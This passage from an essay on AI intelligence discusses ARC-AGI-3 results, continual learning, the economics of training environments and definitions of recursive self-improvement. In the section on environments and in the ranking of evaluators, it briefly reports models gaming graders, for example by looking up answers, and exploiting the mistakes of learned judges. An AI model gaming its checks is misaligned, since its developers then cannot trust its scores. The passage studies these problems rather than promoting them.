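| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The newer models' efficiency is more surprising than their success. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected machines to still need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

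### One model, two scores

The two setups use the same weights, so the difference of almost 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the harness, the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness lets a model keep notes that it chooses to write as it plays. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

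Memory seems to matter more here than how long the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness with the maximum effort.

People designed the adapted harness, so the gap is a real effect of human help. But the help is a better memory, not information about any particular game, so it would add very little to $P$ in Chollet's formula. A person who lost their train of thought after every move and had only notes to go by would also play worse. ARC Prize's human testers did not have this handicap, so in this respect the adapted score is the fairer comparison with people.

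ARC Prize also argues, reasonably, that the standard harness treats all companies' models alike and that a generally intelligent system should be able to write notes good enough to play from. OpenAI had complained in August that the official setup discarded its model's reasoning after each action. It argued that a test always measures a model together with the technical setup around it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. A model that needs a human-designed memory to get from 70% to 100% depends partly on people, but it had already learned most of the games without that memory.

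Other harnesses include much more human thought. Zeng and colleagues wrote one that makes a model work like a physicist. The model has to identify the objects in the game, write the rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the published games without this harness and about 95% with it, although the harness's fallback rule reran the weaker games at a higher setting and kept the better score. The weights were the same, so most of the improvement came from the people who supplied the method. Developers can also study the published games in advance, so the result is weaker evidence of developer-aware generalisation than a score on the secret games would be.

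Two months later GPT-6 Astra was doing much of this itself. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for recording objects, rules and plans. When the testers let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. People had given it a place to run code, but apparently not the tools.

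Some of the human work that used to go into the harness may have moved into training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "years of research" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Keeping the games secret stops developers from preparing a model for a particular game, but not from training it on hundreds of similar ones.

The competition entries show this kind of work more clearly. In December Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes another entry, which reached 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder started with a publicly available language model, compressed it to fit the permitted hardware, trained it further on records of its own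 attempts, and had it keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder says no single choice explains the scores. People did a great deal to make the system a good learner, but it didn't train its weights on the test games and had to learn the rules of each one by playing.

### How much of a head start?

The most serious objection to using these scores as a measure of intelligence comes from Chollet's own rules. He wrote in 2019 that systems with more prior knowledge than people are born with should not take such a test, because the comparison would be unfair. Language models have read far more than any person. Their efficiency scores count only the experience they gain while playing the games, not what they learned in pretraining. Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out whatever an agent learned before the test.

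How much this matters depends on how much of the training text was relevant. The rules of a secret game can't have been in it, but it presumably included many general facts about games, such as that keys open doors and guards patrol. The adults who set the human baseline knew such things too. Nobody has worked out $P$ for a large language model, and Chollet thought it generally impractical to measure prior knowledge in full.

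Some evidence comes from systems without this kind of head start. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network that trains from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles. It scores 44% on the published tasks of the first version and 7% on the second, where the best language models score over 95%. Vakde considers the test still unsolved as a measure of learning from little data, if we exclude large language models and methods that rely on masses of synthetic data or human assumptions. That seems right, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to prior knowledge, because the language models are also vastly larger.

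A defender of the models can reply that people have a head start too, and Chollet agrees. He says that evolution encoded core knowledge in our DNA, and that this is why we learn some things so fast. His test, ARC, is meant to compare people and AI systems fairly by using tasks that need only core knowledge. But he admits that psychologists have not settled what babies know, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

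Legg and Hutter do not have to choose a list of human priors, but they do have to choose a programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language in which it is written. They concede that changing the language can alter which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports the idea of measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is the reason for giving simple environments more weight.

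The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. A retired surgeon may be slow to learn a new technique and still judge a difficult case better than anyone else in the room. Chollet would say that the surgeon's judgement comes from earlier intelligence. That answer is consistent, but most people would call the judgement itself intelligent. Chollet doesn't insist on this, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research and not as the only correct one.

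The games are also much simpler than most of what people have to learn. ARC Prize notes that their rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended, and does not regard GPT-6 Astra as a general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of language models, calls the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but says that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. These are good reasons not to assume that the model would learn a new job as efficiently as a new game, but they give no reason to deny that it learned the games.

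The remaining dispute is over how to classify what training gave the model. Chollet counts innate knowledge about objects or numbers as a head start, which belongs in $P$, but he leaves out innate strategies for learning because he thinks intelligence consists of them. By the same reasoning, if training mainly gave GPT-6 Astra a way of working out unfamiliar rules, this counts as its intelligence, however much human work went into producing it. But if the model mainly gained familiarity with the kinds of games that people invent, its efficiency comes partly from a head start its developers gave it. Chollet concedes that the line between the two is subjective, since knowledge also helps with learning. Testing the model on games with rules unlike anything people have written about would help to separate them, though human players would probably find those games harder too.

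## Whether an intelligent system must go on learning by itself

A language model that works out the rules of one of ARC Prize's games has to work them out again the next time it plays, unless someone saves its notes, because playing doesn't change its weights. A person who came back to the game would remember at least some of the rules. This difference is serious by the continued-learning criterion, which requires an intelligent system to go on learning from its own experience after its makers have finished training it.

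### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, came to a version of this view by using language models in his own work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours on tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rates the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but a model does not improve over time in this way. After he rewrites a few paragraphs of an essay, it starts to make good suggestions, but it loses this sense of his taste when the session ends.

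Patel compares this to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In Patel's example, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never held a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel thinks that people who use language models are in this teacher's position, because they can improve only the notes.

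In December 2025 he added an argument from what AI companies spend their money on, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

- People are good at their jobs because they learn on the job.
- AI companies instead pay experts to prepare models for one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
- A system that learned as people do would not need this preparation.
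- So present systems lack a central part of human intelligence.

Patel doesn't think preparation can ever cover a whole job. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that need judgement. Nobody would build a separate training process for each one, whereas a new lab assistant can learn them all from a few remarks.

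Patel supports the argument by quoting *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025). Millidge calls the practice "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Experts now provide many examples of their reasoning instead of rules, and developers train a model to imitate them. Millidge concludes that present models still lack "the critical core of learning" that a truly general system must have. He says he bases this view on experience in the field and has no detailed evidence for it. He notes, however, that Qwen3, a Chinese model, performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design, and he attributes the improvement almost entirely to better data.

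This is a weaker conclusion than C1, the claim that present systems are not intelligent. Patel wrote in June that "baby general intelligence" is the best short explanation for a model's building a working application from a vague description. He thinks such models have some general intelligence but are still missing something.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Patel considers the objection that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but answers that most jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular company. That is true, but it doesn't justify the inference from spending. A firm that could copy an employee a million times would pay a great deal for that employee's Excel course, even if the employee could have learned Excel at work.

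### What the companies buy

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people who build or use training environments. An environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website with realistic listings, prices and filters. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which is usually automatic. An instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

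Engineers build the software, but specialists often supply the tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) reports that finance workers, doctors and lawyers design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade the model's work. More than 35 companies sell environments, and OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. The prices below come from both articles.

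| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train a model on one task | about $2,400 |

Suppose a company pays $320,000 for human work, buying a website copy for $20,000 and 300 tasks at $1,000 each. If it then spends about $720,000 on computing, human work makes up a little less than a third of the total cost.

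Good tasks are hard to make. Models find ways to score well without doing the work, for instance by looking up the answer in a later version of the program, so builders have to revise a grader many times. They also have to get the difficulty right, since a model learns only when some attempts score better than others. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

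Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for this work, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, with 91% coming from developers of AI models and about two-thirds going to contractors. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it". Foody has a commercial interest in this claim, but his customers evidently think the expertise is worth buying. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors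 to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Even so, developers spend far more on computing. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

Much of the human work used to teach AI systems programming was originally done for other purposes. Kourabi and Dylan Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks that started from 450,000 changes people had proposed to software on the website GitHub. A language model writes the installation instructions for each candidate task. A program then runs the project's tests and keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the human programmer's fix and all the failing tests pass after it. This left 21,336 tasks. People had written the code, the fixes and the tests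 for their own projects.

In this industry, Millidge's comparison with expert systems fits the solutions that specialists write out for models to imitate, but not the tasks that come with only an instruction and a grader.

### Sutton and Javed on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, he says that "All learning is continual" and that only the AI industry treats learning as a phase that ends. He calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, but thinks this is a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He finds it absurd to claim PhD-level expertise for something whose weights never change.

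His reason is what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains other minds. A system's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation, which the system has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet.

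Javed also objects to humans doing part of the work. Developers now train models partly on program-generated synthetic data, and he asks who would decide what data to generate if all the engineers went on holiday. If someone wanted a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat, experts would first have to work out what data it needed, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them.

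Sutton and Javed come closer than anyone else in this dispute to P1, the premise that an intelligent system's gains must come from itself, but they do not accept it as it stands. Sutton sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, and expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones. Javed wants machines to learn from human culture as part of their experience. They object to a system that can learn only what people have prepared for it.

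Sutton's interviewers pointed out that squirrels learn from experience but can't prove theorems, which people learn to do in school. Sutton replied that school is a small and recent part of human learning, and that nobody can teach a child which muscles to move to say "Paris". This is a good reason to think that teaching can't be the whole of learning, but it is weak support for his claim that school is irrelevant to intelligence, since he also says that language and learning from others are extremely important.

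In autumn 2026, OpenAI's model solved open problems in mathematics, mostly after a single prompt, so it had no opportunity to learn from months of work on them. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark about PhDs. But Sutton treats mathematics as a special case. The rules of proof are known in advance, like the rules of chess, so a system can plan without first discovering how its world works. He says that AI has no examples of a system learning a model of the world and then planning with it, though he adds that there may be a counterexample.

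EfficientZero, a program that Patel discusses in a later essay, is at least a partial counterexample to the claim that no AI system learns by simulating experience. It learns to play Atari games and, for each real move, plays dozens of simulated games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner. Javed's narrower claim is easier to defend. He says that no system runs such simulations with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself. His example of a person using such concepts is an athlete who develops private names for the parts of a movement.

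### Why new learning destroys old

Developers could already update a model after every conversation, but this would usually make it worse. Many of a network's abilities depend on the same weights, so adjusting those weights to fit only the new example can damage other abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It computes $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, both weights are 1, and it has correctly learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Now it has to learn that the answer is 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. It currently answers 1. The usual rule changes each weight by

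$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,(\text{target}-y)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is 1, the first weight rises by 2 to 3, and the second stays the same because its input was 0. The new answer is now right, but the old one has changed from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both answers correctly. The algorithm will find them only if it goes on seeing the old example along with the new one.

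For this reason, developers train on large, mixed batches of examples. Someone who learns on the job instead gets a single stream of experience in which most events happen once.

Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The first is to give every weight its own step size, which the system also learns. Weights that support a lot of existing knowledge would then hardly move. In the small example, a tiny step size for the first weight would protect the old answer but leave the new one wrong, so the network also needs somewhere to put new knowledge. The second change is to add units with random connections throughout training and keep the useful ones. Suppose one of these units is active only when the inputs are 1 and 0. If it gets a weight of 2, the new answer becomes 3 and the old answer remains 2.

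An ordinary network has random connections only at the start, and Sutton says it gradually uses up this variety. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding more random connections. But Javed doesn't think developers can apply these methods to a finished language model. They would have to train a new one from the beginning, so that it learned how to keep learning while it learned everything else. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to attempt this and hope to succeed in the next couple of years, but for now it is still a prediction that the problem can be cured in large models.

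### Replies from Mowshowitz and Greenblatt

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel's June essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks models would transform the economy even if they never learned on the job, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. He also thinks some of Patel's complaints are problems of technique. If a model keeps undoing an improvement to a program because it has forgotten the reason for it, someone can explain the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for each other. He adds that Patel's saxophone teacher has advantages no real teacher has, such as the ability to send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary.

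Most of this concerns usefulness, and something can be very useful without being intelligent. Mowshowitz's point about people is a stronger objection to the argument. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and years of residency, and many employees cost their employers more than they bring in for the first few years. If needing extensive preparation showed that a learner lacked the core of intelligence, doctors would lack it too. Patel could fairly answer that doctors don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. But then the difference is how much preparation a learner needs, which the learning-efficiency criterion measures.

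Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees with much of Patel's essay, including the importance of learning on the job. He disagrees that training by trial and error is a different kind of process from human learning. He guesses that people at work mostly learn when a colleague tells them, or they see for themselves, that something has gone well or badly, and they adjust. Developers could train a model on both signals. This would work less well than it does in people because models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience. Greenblatt calls these differences quantitative and says that models are improving at both. He also thinks that something else usually holds models back. He wrote in 2025 that they failed at programming tasks of a few hours because they were confused or bad at acting independently, before learning on the job could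 make much difference.

Mowshowitz is also unconvinced that lifelong learning differs importantly from reinforcement learning, but in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* he mentions that people have the advantage of choosing their own training data. A child who can't get a clean note out of a saxophone decides to practise that note, whereas a model in a training environment gets whichever task comes next.

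If Greenblatt is right, the core that Millidge says is missing is present but weak. That is still a criticism, but it doesn't support a sharp line between intelligent learners and everything else.

### A man who could not form new memories

The continued-learning criterion must also be tested against people who have lost the ability to go on learning. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old American, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events, and he forgot conversations once his attention moved elsewhere. But he could still reason, joke and do crosswords, and two years after the operation he scored 112 on an intelligence test, slightly higher than before it.

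Patel's saxophone students are in a similar position, since each lesson has to begin from notes. Molaison was plainly still intelligent after his operation, so a system does not have to form lasting new knowledge to be intelligent.

A defender of the criterion can reply that Molaison did go on learning. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. He had lost one kind of lasting learning and kept another, but his intelligence doesn't seem to have depended on the kind he kept. If the surgeon had destroyed that too, Molaison could still have followed an argument for ten minutes and found the flaw in it.

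The defender might also say that Molaison had 27 years of experience before his amnesia. That is a good point, but it changes the criterion from continuing to learn to having learned in the past, which is what Dretske required. A language model meets the new criterion because it learned during training, even though people arranged the lessons.

The case shows that someone can be intelligent at a given moment without meeting the criterion. But Molaison could take in new information and use it while he kept it in mind, and someone who couldn't do even that would be much harder to call intelligent. Language models can do this within a session. Lasting learning still matters a great deal to what an intelligent being can become and what work it can do. Molaison needed other people's care for the rest of his life and could not have learned Patel's preferences as an editor over six months.

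### Models that learn in use

AI companies are betting that models can do most work without continuing to learn on their own. Patel describes the bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026): a model that has practised millions of tasks in thousands of environments will acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite mistakes. It could then learn a new job within one session, if the session were long enough to hold six months of experience. Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as efficiently as humans during training, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Brandon Wilson's essay *Schleppy AGI* discusses the same possibility, that a system could reach general ability through a great many prepared skills.

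A reader of Patel's December essay suggests that the learner could be a collective of copies of a model. The collective would notice that it lacked a skill, build an environment to practise it in, and update the shared weights. It might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be gathering the data. If models did all this, the preparation that Patel sees as evidence against them would become their own way of learning. The reader concedes that this wouldn't work for a skill such as winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars.

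Patel makes a similar objection in the 2026 essay. He thinks that to practise a task, a model needs both a clear test of success and the ability to repeat the same situation thousands of times. Repetition is easy with a piece of software, harder with a real online shop such as Amazon, which blocks automated customers, and impossible with an election campaign or a new business. He suspects that this is why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. Better copies of websites may solve the problem for computer use, but they won't let a model repeat an election campaign.

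Longer sessions also need more memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its current session. Its weights hold only 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. He concludes that a model can't keep adding to its session forever and must at some point compress what it has learned into its weights.

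One method is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has spent a week at an accounting firm and has learned that the firm files invoices by client. At one point in its answer, the model gives the word "client" a probability of 90% if it can read the week's record, but only 30% if it can't. The algorithm has the model attempt the task without the record, then adjusts the weights to bring the 30% closer to the 90%, and does the same for every other word of the attempt. Nobody needs to write a grader, and the model doesn't have to memorise the whole week. But the method can pass on only what the model understood during the session, so if it misunderstood the firm's rules, it will learn the misunderstanding.

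Patel also describes a more speculative method he calls dreaming. The model would build its own simulation of the work it had seen and practise in it, as EfficientZero does with Atari games. He admits that simulating a workplace is much harder than simulating a game. Sutton and Javed approve of simulators that the system builds for itself, because it can correct them when they don't match what happens.

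Some AI products already update their models' weights based on how people use them. The programming tool Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests edits and learns from which ones users accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. Javed counts both Tab and Cursor's Composer model as continual learning, but calls this way of learning inefficient because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else who is teaching it. Patel knows of no model that learns different things in its weights for different users, and he attributes this to one person's sessions providing too little data for present methods.

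In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as well as a person does. His 2026 essay sketches what an earlier form might look like at the end of 2027. A model works alongside someone for a week, and the person then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If it gets a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what it learned, and every other user benefits. Such a system would meet the continued-learning criterion, but its training would still be human-in-the-loop, since a person would decide which lessons it kept. A strict reading of P1 would therefore exclude its gains, but it would also exclude those of a human editor who learned the job from Patel's reactions.

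## What counts as a system improving itself

A model that spends a week learning someone's job, and keeps the lessons only if that person approves, does part of the work of improving itself. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on how much of the work the system must do to qualify. The answer matters for P2, the claim that present AI systems' gains come from human judgement, because a gain that a system made by itself would be a counterexample.

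### From Good's machine to modern definitions

The best-known account of self-improvement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

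Under P1, a system is intelligent only if it produces its own improvements. Good reasons in the opposite direction, from a machine that is already more intelligent than people to the conclusion that it could make further improvements. He expected people to build the first such machine, which would then design other machines rather than change itself.

Later writers narrowed the idea. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" for changes that raise a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest version, the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change was beneficial.

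*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-improvement more modestly. A system improves itself if it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, according to some evaluator. The evaluator can be a person, a test suite, a proof checker or another model. The system only has to help, so people can do much of the work.

A formula from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, helps to separate self-improvement from the recursive kind:

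$$X_{k+1}=I_k(X_k;\Phi_k)$$

Here $X_k$ is whatever changes in round $k$, such as a model's weights or its harness. The feedback is $\Phi_k$, and the improver, $I_k$, proposes, tests and applies changes. Improvement is recursive if the improver gets better too.

Suppose an agent takes ten days to find a change that makes it 5% faster at its work. If every further 5% takes another ten days, the agent keeps getting faster but does not get better at finding improvements. If the next one takes eight days and the one after that takes six, the agent may be getting better at improving itself, or its owners may have bought faster computers. Liu and colleagues warn that a series of better agents does not prove that the ability to produce improvements has grown.

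### Strict and loose uses in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were applying the term "recursive self-improvement" to their own work, but they disagreed about its meaning. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that some count any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others count only fully autonomous work. By the looser standard, recursive self-improvement isn't new, because people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the same report. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its current systems.

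Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets a stricter standard for "full" recursive self-improvement, requiring systems that can build their own successors entirely. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not think AI had reached this point. The definition in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) covers both uses: AI helps with AI research, which produces better AI, which helps more. Under this definition, full autonomy is the extreme case.

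In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) recalls a meeting in October 2026 where his group had to list the conditions under which developers should allow recursive self-improvement. They soon had to ask what the term meant. Does it count if people still do some of the steps? What if the AI does everything except supply the hardware, or people only approve its proposals? Conitzer adds that approval may mean little if the people giving it no longer understand the proposals. He compares them to a judge who sees that a program has labelled a defendant "high-risk" and seldom dares to disagree.

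Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for a process with limited human direction, and say that any description of such a process must specify how much people are involved and where. This is good advice, since without those details "autonomous" can describe both a system that people check once a month and one that nobody can stop.

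The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* holds that a system must also get better at judging its own changes, so that each round of changes faces a harder test that the system still can't cheat. This requirement has little to do with autonomy, since a system could run for months without people against a fixed test, or rewrite its own tests while a person approved every change. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that software researchers now use the term even when the model stays fixed and only its prompts, tools or memory improve.

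### What improves, and who checks it

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by two questions. The first is what the system improves:

- its behaviour in use, including its answers, harness and stored skills (393 papers);
- its weights, through training on data or rewards that it helps to generate (340);
- its evaluator (318);
- the research process itself, by proposing ideas and running experiments (139).

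The remaining 60 papers are about theory, limits and safety.

The other question is who validates an improvement, which gives three degrees of loop closure.

| Degree | Who validates the improvement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person reviews each change | A programmer checks code that a model wrote |
| Human auditing | An automatic signal guides the changes, and people inspect the results and decide what to release | A model trains against a test suite |
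| Closed loop | The system validates and applies its own changes | An agent rewrites itself without review |

Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work falls in the middle row, which they call "human-on-the-loop". The closed-loop row contains little work on anything a system might improve, and the least on the research process.

These findings are approximate and cover only published research. One person corrected an automatic classification of the papers, the searches favoured recent work, and companies don't publish everything they do. The middle row also involves more human judgement than its name suggests. It includes OpenAI's training of GPT-3 because a reward model counts as an automatic signal, even though that reward model learned its standards from contractors' rankings.

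The survey is most useful on evaluators, which Chen and colleagues rank from most to least reliable:

1. A formal verifier, such as a proof checker, accepts only steps that follow from the rules. A system can practise against it indefinitely without learning from a false proof.
2. Running a program shows whether it passes its tests, but a program can pass them all and still be wrong.
3. A learned judge, such as a reward model or another language model, can assess almost anything. But it makes mistakes, and a system under training may learn to exploit them.
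4. A model's opinion of itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its own answers, costs almost nothing and is the easiest to fool.

They observe that systems improve most convincingly when their evaluators are near the top of this list, but they describe this as a pattern in the literature rather than a measured law.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* that 69% of 45 recent systems improved against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. In a wider count of 22 fields, they found fewer improvement loops where checking was harder, even after allowing for how capable models were in each field. That could be because such loops work better when checking is easy, or because researchers prefer fields where experiments are cheap. Either way, the method of checking seems to matter more than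 the subject.

### Four systems and four questions

"Self-improving" is too vague a label to settle P2. It is more informative to ask who set a system's goal, made its evaluator, proposed the changes and approved them.

**AlphaGo Zero** is the classic case of learning without human examples. DeepMind's original AlphaGo had trained on millions of positions from games between strong human players. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started a new network with random weights and gave it only the rules. For each position, the network estimated the probability $p_a$ that each move $a$ was best, and a value $v$ between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. A search program then explored possible continuations and produced better probabilities, $\pi_a$. After the game, training reduced the error

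$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (The full formula also penalises large weights.) Suppose the network had given a position a value of 0.2 and then won. Training would raise that value towards 1. If the search had put 60% on a move to which the network gave 30%, training would raise the 30% too.

AlphaGo Zero began by playing Go at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat a much stronger version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11. During training, a new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them. Nobody judged the moves, but people had invented Go, and DeepMind's researchers had designed the search, the network and the 55% rule.

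**DeepSeek-R1-Zero**, described earlier, practised mathematics against an answer key and rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it began with much human knowledge from pretraining. The "Zero" means that the training after pretraining used no demonstrations.

**Absolute Zero** removed the human questions from that stage as well. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both set and solve programming puzzles. As the setter, it might write a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter would run the program to find the output. As the solver, it then had to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. If the solver's average success rate on a puzzle is $\bar r$, the setter's reward is

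$$r_{\text{set}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The setter earns a reward of 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in six of eight. The setter earns nothing for impossible or trivial puzzles. It must therefore find puzzles that are hard but within the solver's reach, which is work that companies pay builders of training environments to do.

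The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Coder, a pretrained coding model with 7 billion weights. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although it practised only on code. People chose the kinds of puzzle, the reward formula and the programming language, but they didn't write the curriculum.

**The Darwin Gödel Machine** (Zhang et al., 2025) changes its harness instead of its weights, and it replaces Schmidhuber's requirement of proof with testing. It starts with a simple programming agent built around a fixed language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, examines some of its failures, and has it edit its own code. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive with its test score. Weaker agents can stay because a poor version sometimes leads to a better one.

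After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to compare several attempted solutions. When the researchers had the original agent make all the edits, the agents improved less. This is some evidence of recursion, because agents that were better at programming were also better at modifying agents. But people had set the archive's rules and written the tests.

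| System | Who set the goal? | Who made the evaluator? | Who proposed changes? | Who approved them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Researchers | The inventors of Go; researchers added the 55% rule | The training algorithm, using games the network played | A match between networks |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Researchers | People who wrote answers, tests and scoring rules | The training algorithm, using the model's solutions | Automatic scores |
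| Absolute Zero | Researchers | Designers of Python and of the reward formula | The training algorithm, using the model's puzzles and solutions | Automatic scores |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | Programmers who wrote the tests | The agents | Automatic test scores |

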